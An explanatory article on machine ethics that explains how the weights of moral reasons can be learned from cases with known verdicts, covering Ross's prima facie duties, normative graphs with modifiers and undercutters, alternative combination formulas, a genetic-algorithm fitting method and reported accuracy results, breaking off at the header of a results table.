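# Learning the Weights of Moral Reasons from Cases with Known Verdicts

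## Moral reasons, their weights and the idea of learning them

Machine ethics is the field concerned with building machines that act in morally acceptable ways. Its researchers need to put moral information into a form computers can use. One method starts from cases with known verdicts, such as that a certain action is forbidden in a certain situation. A computer uses these verdicts to estimate how much each moral consideration counts, then applies the estimates to cases nobody has judged yet. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit developed a version of this method in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024). It is based on an account of morality that many philosophers accept, in which reasons of different weights compete to settle what a person should do. As far as the three researchers know, nobody had applied that account to machine ethics before.

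Maria has promised to meet a friend for dinner. On her way she sees a child drowning, and if she stops to help she will miss the dinner. Nearly everyone agrees that she must save the child. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use a case of this kind, taken from the philosopher Peter Singer, to separate two levels of moral talk. The first is the verdict, the overall assessment of an action as permitted, required (the only permitted option) or forbidden. The second consists of the facts that bear on the verdict, which philosophers call normative reasons. The child's danger is a reason to stop, while the promise is a reason to go to dinner and so counts against stopping. Most facts about a situation are not reasons. For example, the average height of the doctors doesn't matter to someone thinking of giving money to Doctors Without Borders, but it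 does matter that people are dying for want of a doctor.

A reason contributes to the verdict without settling it. When Maria saves the child, her promise still counts as a reason, but the more important reason to save the child outweighs it. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the promise still helps to explain why she feels she should apologise to her friend, although she did the right thing.

The weight of a reason is how much it counts towards the verdict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Weighing Reasons*, Tucker discusses a case much like Maria's, with a child in a burning building. He gives the reason to save the child 100 units of weight and the reason to keep the promise 25. He offers these figures only as an illustration, since philosophers dispute whether moral weights have precise numerical values. Anyone who uses a computer to estimate weights has to assume that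 numbers can represent them at least well enough to be useful.

### The balance scale

The usual picture is a scale with two pans, one holding the reasons for an action and the other the reasons against it. The action is required if the reasons for it weigh more, forbidden if the reasons against it weigh more, and optional if the pans balance. On Tucker's figures, the weight for stopping is 100 units and the weight against is 25, so Maria must stop. Her friend might also be lonely or have travelled a long way, and each such fact would add to the weight against stopping. On the simplest assumption, that weights add up like physical ones, extra reasons worth exactly 75 units would leave Maria free to choose, and anything more would make stopping forbidden.

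Most choices offer more than two options, so the scale has to compare them two at a time. On a standard principle that Tucker sets out, an option is permitted when no alternative has weightier reasons behind it. Someone with a job and two outside offers may keep the job as long as neither offer has weightier reasons behind it, and must keep it only if the reasons for staying outweigh the reasons for each offer.

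Some philosophers distrust the picture, partly because they find moral weight too unlike the weight of physical objects. Tucker stays neutral on the analogy and uses "weight" to mean how much something directly matters. The scale describes how the verdict depends on the facts, not how Maria should think at the water's edge. Some facts matter only indirectly, by affecting the weight of a reason. Modifiers strengthen or weaken a reason, while undercutters remove its weight altogether. If the friend had released Maria from her promise, that would be an undercutter.

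### Ross's *prima facie* duties

This picture goes back to a theory by the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considers a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross has no doubt that the man may break it. The philosopher G. E. Moore would have said this is because the rescue produces more good. Ross thinks instead that the man has two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that the second is in the circumstances "more of a duty".

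He calls such considerations *prima facie* duties. An act is a *prima facie* duty if it has a feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper were no other morally significant feature in play. His list has seven entries:

- fidelity (keeping promises, and not lying)
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude for services received
- justice, in the sense of happiness distributed according to merit
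- beneficence
- self-improvement
- not injuring others

Later in the same chapter, Ross includes justice and self-improvement in a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) credits him with five basic duties. Some philosophers now interpret these duties as moral reasons, though others disagree.

Ross's test for a right act works much like a balance scale. Of all the acts open to the agent, the right one has the greatest balance of *prima facie* rightness over *prima facie* wrongness. He holds that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to benefit them, and that promises, reparation and gratitude bind us strongly. Beyond that he sees no general rules for comparing duties, and he quotes Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." He compares this judgement to judging a poem, where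 a reader can list particular beauties and defects but cannot deduce from the list how good the whole poem is. The political philosopher John Rawls complained that a theory of this kind is "half a conception", because people who weigh the principles differently have no further basis for argument.

Fitted weights would replace an unexplained judgement with a number that others can inspect. They would not by themselves provide the ethical criteria Rawls wanted for the weighing, because a number that reproduces someone's verdicts is not yet a criterion. Ross offers some encouragement for this approach. He compares the moral convictions of thoughtful people to the sense-perceptions on which a natural science rests, and a computer that estimates weights from verdicts likewise uses those convictions as data. But Ross was surer of his principles than of any particular verdict, so a method that takes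 the verdicts as known assumes more certainty about them than he had. He thought it self-evident that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, but only probable, in any given case, that one ought to keep it.

### One picture for rival theories

People who disagree about ethics can still agree that moral reasons are weighed against each other. An act utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counts only consequences as reasons and weighs them by how good or bad they are. Even a crude version on which only pleasure matters involves weighing. In an example of Tucker's, Jenny can take only one guest to a party, so Joe's pleasure has to be weighed against Jack's. A follower of Ross accepts seven kinds of reason. In Maria's case, the utilitarian counts the friend's disappointment against saving the child, and the follower of Ross also counts the bare fact that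 she promised, but both conclude that she must save the child.

Ross devised a case in which utilitarianism conflicts with the duty to keep a promise. Keeping a promise to A would bring A 1,000 units of good. Doing something else would bring 1,001 units to B, to whom the agent has promised nothing, and all other consequences are equal. A utilitarian has to break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thinks this takes promises too lightly, though he allows that a much larger gap might justify breaking the promise.

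The disagreement can be restated in terms of weights. Let *p* be the weight of the promise as such, in the same units as the good. The agent must keep the promise if 1,000 + *p* is greater than 1,001, that is, if *p* is greater than 1. For the utilitarian, *p* is zero. Now suppose that someone who shares Ross's view of this case also judges that the agent must break the promise if B would gain 1,500. Then 1,500 is greater than 1,000 + *p*, so *p* is less than 500. Together, these two verdicts imply that *p* is between 1 and 500, even though the person never named a weight for promises. Learning weights from cases extends this inference to many reasons and many verdicts at once.

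According to Knoks and Slavkovik, philosophers widely accept that reasons, together with the core verdicts, capture the common structure of most ethical theories, and that the theories differ over which facts are reasons. This is useful to a designer because the same software can serve a utilitarian hospital board and a Rossian one, provided that each supplies its own list of reasons and its own verdicts. Some theories may not fit this structure. Tucker notes that Kant's categorical imperative and standard forms of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results, may involve no competition between considerations. A further difficulty, even in theories that do fit, is that the order of importance can change from case to case. The child's welfare outweighs the promise when the child is drowning, but Ross held that promises normally come before benevolence and yield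 only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

### Writing the reasons, learning the weights

Designers have tried three broad ways to give machines ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 such systems, traces this division to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005).

Top-down designers write a machine's moral rules by hand. For Maria's case, they might write a rule to keep promises unless a life is at stake. Anyone can read the rule and see why the machine acted as it did, but the designers have to foresee every circumstance that might matter, including a serious but non-fatal injury or a promise to deliver someone's medicine.

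Bottom-up designers let the machine learn from examples. The best-known such system is Delphi, a neural network. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), its makers trained it on 1.7 million human annotations. Alcaraz and colleagues credit Delphi with an impressive ability to handle new situations, but they object that with bottom-up systems generally, it is unclear what moral information the machine has picked up, and hence how to make sense of its decisions. A related complaint applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that the only justification available for such a program's decision is that "it maximized the reward".

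Hybrid systems combine hand-written structure with learning. GenEth, an early example, derives general principles from experts' verdicts. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), critics say that some hybrids without an explicit ethical theory inherit both the rigidity of top-down systems and the opacity of bottom-up ones. Whether a hybrid avoids these problems depends largely on which parts the designer writes and which the machine learns.

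Alcaraz and colleagues have people specify which facts count for or against which actions, and the computer estimates how much each one counts. This division makes sense because most people can say that a promise and a child's life both matter, and can give a firm verdict on Maria's case, but could not say whether the promise deserves 25 units of weight or 40. It also produces a result that a person can read, since every number belongs to a named reason. If the machine went to dinner and let the child drown, an inspector could look up the two weights and find the fault. A large neural network, by contrast, may have no single number that stands for promises.

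However, the hand-written part has to be right. If the designers leave out a reason that shaped the verdicts, the computer cannot add it and may distort the other weights to compensate. Alcaraz and colleagues concede that they have no new proposal for obtaining the list of reasons or the cases. They suggest consulting experts, such as professional ethicists working in an area they understand well.

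### Training cases and held-out cases

The researcher starts with a set of labelled cases, each of which describes a choice and gives its known verdicts, and divides them into training cases and held-out cases. The computer tries out weights on the training cases, checks how many of the known verdicts they reproduce, and adjusts them to reproduce more. The researcher keeps back the held-out cases until the weights are final. The computer then uses those weights to work out verdicts for the held-out cases, and the researcher compares its answers with the known verdicts. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so 270 correct answers on 300 held-out cases give an accuracy of 90 per cent.

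Some cases have to be held back from training to test whether the weights work on new cases, because success on the training cases proves little. A program that stored every training case with its answer would score perfectly on those cases but fail on a new one that differed in any detail.

In their main experiments, Alcaraz and colleagues used 500 cases, 200 for training and 300 held out. A program generated abstract reasons with random weights, calculated which options were permissible, and then deleted the weights for the computer to recover. Because the right answers are certain, this tests the fitting cleanly, but it doesn't test the method on real moral judgements, and the researchers say their framework is not ready for use. When they skipped the learning and gave every reason the same weight, they still got roughly 70 per cent of cases right under three of their four formulas for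 combining weights and 62 per cent under the other, so much of the accuracy came from knowing which reasons bear on which options.

Fitted weights can accurately predict the verdicts in held-out cases without being correct. In Ross's example, a promise worth 2 units and a promise worth 400 yield the same two verdicts, and in Maria's case the verdict is the same even if the promise as such is worth nothing. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, measuring separately whether a model reaches the same moral judgement as people and whether it expresses similar grounds. Whether fitted weights predict the verdicts in new cases is therefore a separate question from whether they are the true weights, the ones that the reasons have in the morality behind the verdicts.

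## Describing a case as a graph of weighted reasons

Before a computer can estimate any weights, someone has to write each case down in a form it can calculate with. *Reason-Based Detachment* points out that philosophers have worked out their ideas about scales of reasons mostly in informal terms. Such terms don't specify exactly how much weight a promise loses when, say, the friend no longer minds much whether Maria comes to dinner. In *Reasons in Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Streit, de Wit and Knoks (2023) replaced the scales with a precise model from formal argumentation, a branch of computer science that studies how arguments support and attack one another. Alcaraz and colleagues use the same kind of model for learning. They describe each case as a normative graph, a diagram that gives each relevant fact a weight and links it to whatever it bears on.

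### Reasons, modifiers and undercutters

Their worked example is deliberately homely. A man's mother gave him a piece of cake yesterday and made him promise to eat it. Now he is on a video call with her, with the cake in front of him and his hungry niece beside him. Either of them would enjoy it. Earlier today the niece stole a toy from another child, and it would be unfair to reward stealing with cake. He can only eat the cake or give it to her. The example contains five reasons:

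- his promise, for eating: 2
- his own pleasure, for eating: 2
- the niece's hunger, for giving: 3
- the niece's pleasure, for giving: 2
- the theft, against giving: 3

Formally, each reason is a record with four entries: a fact, the option it bears on, a default weight of zero or more, and a polarity (whether the fact counts for or against the option). The researchers made up these weights for illustration. In use, a search program called a genetic algorithm has to estimate the weights.

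The niece then sincerely regrets the theft, and the man's mother, seeing the hungry look on the niece's face, releases him from his promise. The release is an undercutter of the promise, with a weight of 3. The regret is an attenuator, a modifier that weakens its target, in this case the theft, and it has a weight of 2. Neither fact is itself a reason. An amplifier is a modifier that strengthens its target. For instance, the theft might count for more if the niece had taken the toy from a much younger child. Modifiers and undercutters have records like those of reasons, except that their records point to another consideration instead of an option.

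One modifier or undercutter can therefore act on another. Suppose the niece tricked her grandmother into releasing the man. The trick would undercut the release, leaving it with no weight, and the promise would regain its full weight. The computer starts with the considerations that nothing else affects, because their final weights equal their default weights. It then works from there to the reasons.

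This procedure needs a starting point, so the graph cannot contain cycles. If two undercutters each removed the other's weight, each would count only if the other did not, and the graph would not determine which one counted. Alcaraz and colleagues take this restriction from the philosophical literature, which implicitly assumes that modifiers and undercutters never form loops and that only finitely many considerations bear on any case.

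One large graph can cover a whole area of decisions. Each case is the part of the graph whose facts hold in it, and every consideration has the same default weight wherever it appears. These shared weights make learning possible, because a verdict about one promise is then evidence about others.

### Four formulas for the final weight

Undercutters are simple. If an undercutter has any positive final weight, its target has a final weight of zero, so it makes no difference whether the release weighs 3 or 0.1. Amplifiers and attenuators are matters of degree, and Alcaraz and colleagues offer four formulas for them. Let *w* be the default weight of a consideration that nothing undercuts, *A* the sum of the final weights of its amplifiers, and *B* the sum of the final weights of its attenuators. Its final weight is then:

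- **Additive:** *w* + *A* − *B*, or zero if that is negative.
- **Multiplicative:** *w* multiplied by (1 + the weight of the amplifier) for each amplifier in turn, and divided by (1 + the weight of the attenuator) for each attenuator in turn.
- **First mixed:** *w* × (1 + *A*) ÷ (1 + *B*).
- **Second mixed:** *w* × (1 + *A* − *B*) if *A* is at least as great as *B*, and otherwise *w* ÷ (1 + *B* − *A*).

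The effect of a modifier's weight depends on the formula. An attenuator of weight 2, acting alone, subtracts two from a reason's weight under the additive formula but divides it by three under the others. Under the additive formula, a strong enough attenuator can also reduce a reason's weight to zero, as an undercutter would, and an amplifier can give weight to a fact whose default weight is zero. The other three formulas multiply or divide the default weight, so an attenuator can never reduce a reason's weight to zero and an amplifier has no effect on a fact whose default weight is zero.

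### From final weights to a verdict

For each option, the computer adds up the final weights of the reasons for it and subtracts those of the reasons against it. An option is permitted if no other option has a higher total, and forbidden otherwise. An option with a negative total is therefore still permitted if every alternative is at least as bad. At least one option is always permitted, so the model cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Two options can both be permitted only if their totals are exactly equal, which is one motive for giving each reason two weights, one for justifying and one for requiring.

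In the cake example, the release reduces the promise to zero, which leaves only the man's own pleasure in favour of eating, for a total of 2. The theft starts at 3. The additive formula subtracts 2 for the niece's regret and the other three divide by 3, so all four give the theft a final weight of 1. The total for giving is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the man must give the cake to his niece. The same weights settle other versions of the story:

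| Circumstances | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise released, theft regretted | 2 | 4 | Giving required |
| Promise not released, theft regretted | 4 | 4 | Both permitted |
| Promise released, theft not regretted | 2 | 2 | Both permitted |
| Promise not released, theft not regretted | 4 | 2 | Eating required |
| Promise released, no theft at all | 2 | 5 | Giving required |
| Promise released, theft regretted, niece not hungry | 2 | 1 | Eating required |

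With neither the release nor the regret, he must eat the cake. Either one alone produces a tie, and both together require him to give the cake away.

The four formulas agree here because of the numbers in the example. With a single attenuator, the additive formula matches the others only if the attenuator weighs one unit less than the reason it weakens, as 2 does with 3. Suppose instead that two amplifiers of weight 2 make the theft worse, and that the regret weighs 5. The theft's final weight is then 2 under the additive formula, 4.5 under the multiplicative, 2.5 under the first mixed and 1.5 under the second mixed. If the mother has released the promise, eating the cake scores 2. Giving it away scores only 0.5 under the multiplicative formula, so the man must eat it, while under the other three he must give it away. A designer who picks a formula is therefore making a moral assumption.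 Alcaraz and colleagues admit that each formula may seem arbitrary on its own.

### Why a reason's weight can change

A simpler graph, without modifiers or undercutters, would suit atomism, the view that a fact which is a reason in one situation is a reason of the same weight and polarity in every other. Holism denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most ethical theory seems to have taken atomism for granted until the end of the twentieth century, and holism may now have more support, largely through the work of Jonathan Dancy. His examples include a promise made under coercion, which may give one no reason at all to keep it. Someone's need for help counts for more if nobody else is around to help, and for less if they got into trouble through their own fault. Someone's enjoyment of an activity is usually a reason to help them do it. If they enjoy humiliating people,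 their enjoyment seems to be a reason not to help, though some holists reject this example.

Dancy took holism to be incompatible with weighing reasons on a scale. On what he calls the kitchen scale model, a reason keeps its weight whatever else is present, just as a kilogram of butter does. In *A Holist Balance Scale*, Tucker (2022) replies that weighing reasons on a scale does not require this assumption. He distinguishes a reason's default weight, which it has in itself, from its embedded weight, which it has in a particular situation and which is the final weight in the graph. Only embedded weights go on the scale. A coerced promise has a default weight but adds nothing to the scale, because the coercion removes its embedded weight. Even butter is somewhat similar, since it weighs less in space than on Earth. Tucker requires that a reason's weight stay the same once the relevant circumstances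 are fixed. In a later book, *The Weight of Reasons*, he compares default weight to mass, which determines an object's weight together with its surroundings.

Alcaraz and colleagues adopt this view, but an atomist can also use their graph by leaving out the modifiers and undercutters. The graph is incompatible with Dancy's more extreme position, particularism, on which no finite set of principles could capture how circumstances affect reasons. It also lacks one of Tucker's tools, the enabler, which gives weight to a fact that has none by default. For example, the ability to feel might make a creature's wellbeing matter, so that benefits to beavers count but benefits to bacteria don't. A designer can imitate an enabler only with the additive formula, by applying an amplifier to a reason of weight zero. No formula can turn a reason for an option into a reason against it, since final weights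 never fall below zero. To represent the pleasure of humiliating people as a reason against an option, a designer would need to undercut the usual reason that pleasure provides and add a separate reason against the option.

Tucker's main argument for holism concerns partiality. A man can save his wife or two strangers, but not all three. If each life gave him an equally weighty reason, he would have to save the strangers, yet most people think he may save his wife. The marriage might give him a second reason to save her, or it might amplify the reason her life already gives him. Tucker prefers the amplifier view because it fits how a loving husband would think. Her death would matter more to him than the deaths of two strangers. He would not think that he should save the strangers if he were losing only his wife, but may save her because he would also lose his marriage.

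Suppose each life weighs 10 units. An amplifier that doubles the wife's 10 brings her side to 20, and so does adding a separate reason worth 10. He may save her on either graph, so a computer given only this verdict could not distinguish the two. Tucker's argument relies on the husband's motives, which labelled cases do not include, so whoever draws the graph has to choose between them on other grounds.

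### Do reasons add up?

The rule for verdicts assumes that the weights of separate reasons add up. Alcaraz and colleagues chose addition as the simplest option they could think of, and say that the model could combine weights differently. Brown, in *The composition of reasons*, proposes that several reasons combine into one complex reason, whose weight is their combined weight. If the weight of a combination did not depend on the weights of its parts, ten reasons would need 1,023 separate weights, one for each possible combination, rather than the ten needed with addition.

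The philosopher John Horty gives a well-known counterexample. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but on a hot and rainy day the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain cools the runner. Suppose the reason for running weighs 4, and heat and rain each weigh 5 against it. Either alone rules out the run. Adding them gives 10 against 4, which rules it out even more firmly, although a run would be fine. No other weights would help, because if heat alone is enough to forbid the run, adding more weight on the same side can't make it permissible.

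Tucker and other philosophers answer that heat and rain are not basic reasons. They matter only because they make running miserable, so only the misery should be weighed. In another example, both reasons are basic. Shooting Vic would cause pain, and it would cause severe pain. Each is a reason not to shoot, but adding their weights would count some of the pain twice. Tucker points out that physical weight isn't additive in this way either, since we don't weigh a phone by adding the weight of its processor to the weight of the whole phone.

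He therefore defends a restricted principle, that the total weight of the reasons for an option is the sum of the embedded weights of the basic reasons for it, with any overlap counted only once. A graph that follows this principle should not include both "it would hurt him" and "it would hurt him badly" as independent reasons. Where two facts matter only through a third, it should include the third instead.

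The options also need to be listed carefully. In a case that Tucker adapts from the philosopher Shyam Nair, someone has to pay a $25 toll to cross a bridge into town, where a dinner with friends and a film take place at the same time. Suppose the dinner and the film are each worth 20, and the toll counts 25 against crossing. If the graph has a single option, "cross the bridge", with dinner and film as two reasons for it, the computer will add both values even though the person can't attend both. Crossing then scores 15 and beats staying at home, which scores zero. If crossing for dinner and crossing for the film are separate options, each scores −5, and staying at home is required.

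These repairs don't work for Tucker's own hardest case. A benefit to Bert weighs 10 when only Bert can benefit, and the same goes for Ernie, but when both can benefit the total is 18 instead of 20. Both benefits are basic and they do not overlap. Tucker uses holism to defend addition. Each benefit attenuates the other, so each has an embedded weight of 9, and the two add up to 18. This doesn't violate the ban on cycles, because the fact that Bert benefits enters the graph twice, once as a reason to act and once as an attenuator of the reason that Ernie provides, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The same method would work for heat and rain. If each reduces the other's weight by 4, each weighs 1 when they occur together, and the run scores 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

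The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that this is too easy, because a holist could escape any counterexample by inventing suitable modifiers. Tucker replies that nobody may invent them one case at a time. A fact that modifies a reason in one case must do so across a wide range of cases, so a badly chosen modifier will eventually produce implausible verdicts. His method is to start with acts whose status is clear and work back to the default weights, modifiers and undercutters that would explain it. He warns that anyone who overlooks an amplifier will overestimate the default weight of the reason it strengthens. Alcaraz and colleagues use a computer to make the same kind of inference. Their method partly answers Drai, since a modifier added to fit one training case may well give wrong verdicts on held-out cases. Streit (2024), in *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions*, also uses a holist model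 of this kind to answer philosophical objections to weighing.

*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) gives a different argument against adding weights. It starts from two ordinary patterns. In the first, a witness should affirm that the defendant plotted against the state only if doing so would be both honest and just. In the second, someone who promised Grandma to give money to the homeless has two reasons to give to a person in need, the promise and kindness, and either would be enough. In Keeling's version of the additive model, a feature that counts in favour of an act when present counts against it by the same amount when absent. If two such features have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a case with only the first scores *w*₁ − *w*₂, and a case with only the second scores *w*₂ − *w*₁.

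The two scores are negatives of each other, so they can lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. In the witness's case, a tie must then not be enough to permit the act, but in the case of the promise to Grandma it must be enough, so no single rule about ties gives both verdicts. Keeling also considers using a different rule for each pattern, but something other than the weights of reasons would then decide the verdict. The particular reasons cannot determine which rule applies either, because the same two facts can produce either pattern. The pattern depends on whether a witness has to say that both of two defendants entered the bank or only that at least one did. A defender of addition can reply that honesty is the only basic reason here. Keeling takes this reply seriously and tries to answer it with further examples.

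How much this threatens the normative graph depends on the reasons on the other side. Take the cake example without the theft, so that only the niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) bear on giving. While the promise holds, eating scores 4, so giving is permitted only if she is both hungry and would enjoy the cake. Once the mother has released the promise, eating scores 2, and either fact is enough. The same weights and the same rule about ties produce both patterns. Keeling limits his theorem to cases in which all the other considerations balance exactly, so this doesn't refute him. He adds that something close to the dilemma remains if absent features count for nothing, because the model then can't represent cases like the witness's, in which neither reason is enough alone. But most moral choices involve something on the other side, if only the burden of acting, so the problem is more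 serious for a general theory of reasons than for a graph of a particular area. Tucker doesn't regard addition as essential to weighing, so he keeps a fallback that drops it.

### Ranking reasons without numbers

Horty's own theory, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), has no numerical weights. It uses default logic, in which rules hold unless something overrides them. The man's promise supports a rule with the conclusion that he should eat the cake, and the niece's hunger supports a rule with the opposite conclusion. A ranking determines which rule prevails when they conflict, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Other rules can take a rule out of consideration, as an undercutter does. The absence of numbers will appeal to philosophers who doubt that a promise could have a precise numerical weight.

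Alcaraz and colleagues object that a ranking provides no natural way to combine reasons. Suppose the promise still holds and the man would enjoy the cake, while the niece is hungry but doesn't much like cake and has stolen nothing. With the example's weights, eating wins 4 to 3, although hunger outweighs the promise and the man's pleasure individually. In a ranking that puts hunger above each of them, the man must give the cake away. For eating to win, someone has to add a rule that ranks the promise and the pleasure together above hunger, and do the same for every other combination that matters. These extra rules help in the case of heat and rain, because a rule for days that are both hot and rainy can rank below the reason for running even though heat and rain each rank above it.

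Other formal models are based on decision theory or probability. Sher (2018) built one to show how the weights of reasons combine when the reasons are logically related. Alcaraz and colleagues think such models can combine weights but seem unable to represent modifiers and undercutters explicitly and naturally. The normative graph can do both, provided we accept that every weight is an exact number and that any two reasons can be compared.

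## Fitting the weights and testing the predictions

A normative graph shows which facts bear on which options, but not how much they count. The cake example has seven unknown weights: five for the reasons, one for the niece's regret and one for the mother's release of the promise. Fitting the weights means finding values for which the graph gives the known verdict in every training case, or in as many as possible. This is a standard statistical problem with several good solutions when the graph has no modifiers, but modifiers make it harder.

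### Verdicts as inequalities

Let *p* be the weight of the man's promise, *m* the weight of his own pleasure, *h* the weight of his niece's hunger, *n* the weight of her pleasure and *t* the weight of her theft. Suppose an expert judges that he must eat the cake if the promise still holds and the niece doesn't regret the theft. The graph gives this verdict only if

*p* + *m* > *h* + *n* − *t*

The expert also judges that he must give the cake away if his mother has released him and his niece stole nothing. The release removes *p* from the sum, so *h* + *n* > *m*. Each verdict excludes some combinations of weights. A case with five options, one of which is required, gives four inequalities, one for each alternative. If two options are permitted, their totals must be equal, which gives an equation.

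Linear programming is a technique for finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities like these. The designer can add the condition that no weight is negative. If the verdicts contradict each other, the designer can let each inequality fail by some amount and have the computer make the total failure as small as possible. Decision analysts use the same technique in a family of methods called UTA, which infer how much someone values each feature of the options from that person's overall judgements (Siskos, Grigoroudis and Matsatsinis, 2016).

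The perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms, is simpler still. It starts with arbitrary weights and goes through the cases one at a time. Whenever it gets a verdict wrong, it raises the weights of the reasons that favour the right option and lowers those of the reasons that favour the option it wrongly selected. If some set of weights satisfies every inequality, the perceptron will eventually find one that does.

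Logistic regression replaces the firm verdict with a probability. Let *E* be the total for eating the cake and *G* the total for giving it away. The probability that the expert's verdict is for eating is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*E* − *G*)))

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. If eating leads 4 to 2, as it does when the promise holds and the theft is not regretted, the probability is 0.88. With more than two options, the computer takes the exponential of each total and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. It then searches for the weights that make the known verdicts most probable. The method still works when verdicts contradict each other, but the highest achievable probability is lower.

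The niece's regret complicates all three methods. If its weight is *r*, a regretted theft weighs *t* ÷ (1 + *r*) under the multiplicative formula. The verdict is that the man must give the cake away when the promise is released and the niece regrets the theft, so *h* + *n* − *t* ÷ (1 + *r*) > *m*. This inequality is not linear, because it divides one unknown by an expression containing another. Under the additive formula the theft weighs *t* − *r*, which is linear, but only while *r* is smaller than *t*. Otherwise the theft weighs zero and a different inequality applies.

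A designer could avoid this by treating the regretted theft as a separate reason with its own weight. But a reason with ten modifiers would then need 1,024 weights, one for each combination of modifiers, and a verdict about one combination would provide no evidence about the others.

Standard machine learning methods can handle nonlinear inequalities. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021), in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms*, work with similar graphs, in which arguments support and attack each other. They point out that a graph with no intermediate layers is a logistic regression on yes-or-no features, and that a graph with such layers is a kind of neural network. Ordinary neural-network training can therefore find the weights. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Spieler and colleagues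 use a genetic algorithm to choose the links in the graph. On three standard datasets, their graphs classified about as well as decision trees. Alcaraz and colleagues instead have people draw the links and use a genetic algorithm to find the weights.

The way they score a set of weights gives them a reason for this choice. The score is the number of training cases in which the weights give exactly the right set of permitted options. Permitting one option too many counts as a failure, just like getting everything wrong. Raising the weight of the promise from 2 to 2.01 will usually leave the score unchanged, so there is no slope to show which direction is an improvement. When a verdict does change, the score can jump by a whole case. In *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, Manwani and Sastry (2011) explain that standard optimisation techniques don't work on scores that jump like this,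 and they call for better methods that don't depend on slopes. A genetic algorithm is one such method.

One could also drop exact-match scoring and adjust the weights to raise the logistic probability of the known verdicts. This should be feasible, because under three of the four formulas the final weights change smoothly as the weights are adjusted. Alcaraz and colleagues do not compare their method with logistic regression or any other method, and they say it may be only one of many that work.

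### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, preserves the better ones, mixes them and makes random changes. Here a candidate is a list of numbers between 0 and 5, one for each consideration in the graph. There are ten candidates, and at the start every weight in every candidate is 2.5. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

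1. **Evaluation.** It counts how many of the training verdicts each candidate reproduces. This count is the candidate's fitness.
2. **Selection.** The fitter a candidate is, the more likely it is to survive. Some of the fittest go through to the next generation unchanged.
3. **Crossover.** Offspring replace 40 per cent of the population. The algorithm cuts two parents' lists at the same point and swaps the parts after the cut.
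4. **Mutation.** It picks one weight at random in a candidate and replaces it with a random number between 0 and 5.

In the cake example, each candidate is a list of five weights, in the order promise, own pleasure, hunger, niece's pleasure, theft. Two candidates might be (4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1) and (2.5, 2.5, 3.7, 2.5, 2.5). If the cut falls after the second number, their offspring are (4, 2.5, 3.7, 2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1). The first offspring combines one parent's higher weight for the promise with the other's higher weight for hunger, and may reproduce more verdicts than either parent did.

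Alcaraz and colleagues replace a mutated weight with a new value instead of adjusting it slightly, because small steps can leave a search stuck at a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best available. The algorithm stops when a candidate reproduces every training verdict or after 100 generations, then returns the best candidate it has.

All ten candidates are identical at the start, so crossover has no effect until mutation makes them differ. The search therefore starts from equal weights and changes them one at a time. Even if every candidate mutated in every generation, a run would try only 1,000 new values, an average of 20 per weight in a graph with 50 considerations. A weight that makes little difference to the training verdicts could easily still be at its starting value of 2.5 when the run ends.

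### Accuracy as the graph grows

Alcaraz and colleagues ran four experiments on their computer-generated cases, 200 for training and 300 held out. Their program drew the cases from a large random graph with five options. Every consideration in the graph had a weight between 0 and 5, to one decimal place. The program then deleted the weights.

The first experiment used the additive formula throughout and varied the number of considerations from 5 to 100, with 20 runs at each size. Accuracy on the held-out cases fell gradually as the graphs grew, to roughly 90 per cent with 50 considerations and well above 80 per cent with 100. Running time rose roughly in proportion to graph size.

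The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the graph grew, because 200 cases would cover a smaller share of it. If all 50 considerations are plain reasons, each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible cases, or about a million billion. Memorising 200 of them therefore can't explain an accuracy of 90 per cent.

The limited search may also explain part of the decline. With 100 considerations, the algorithm can try at most ten values for each weight, and the researchers gave it no extra generations for the larger graphs. Running it longer on the same 200 cases would show whether it lacked data or time.

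Some errors come from exact ties. Because the deleted weights had only one decimal place, two options would occasionally have had the same total, making both permitted. The algorithm draws its new weights from a much finer scale, so it would almost never reproduce such a tie except by leaving weights at 2.5.

In a summary for a November 2024 conference, Alcaraz and colleagues reported accuracy of 95 per cent or more "under reasonable circumstances" and 80 per cent or more when the training cases are a small share of the possible cases. But most of their published averages for graphs with 50 considerations are a little below 95 per cent.

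### Fitting with the wrong formula

The designer also has to choose one of the four formulas for combining modifiers with reasons, and nobody knows which, if any, fits actual moral verdicts. In the second experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues tested how much a wrong choice would matter. They generated a set of verdicts with each formula, then fitted weights to each set using all four formulas in turn. They used graphs of 50 considerations and averaged the results over 20 runs. The table gives the percentage of held-out cases that the fitted weights predicted correctly.

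| Formula used for fitting | Additive verdicts | Multiplicative verdicts | First mixed verdicts | Second mixed verdicts |
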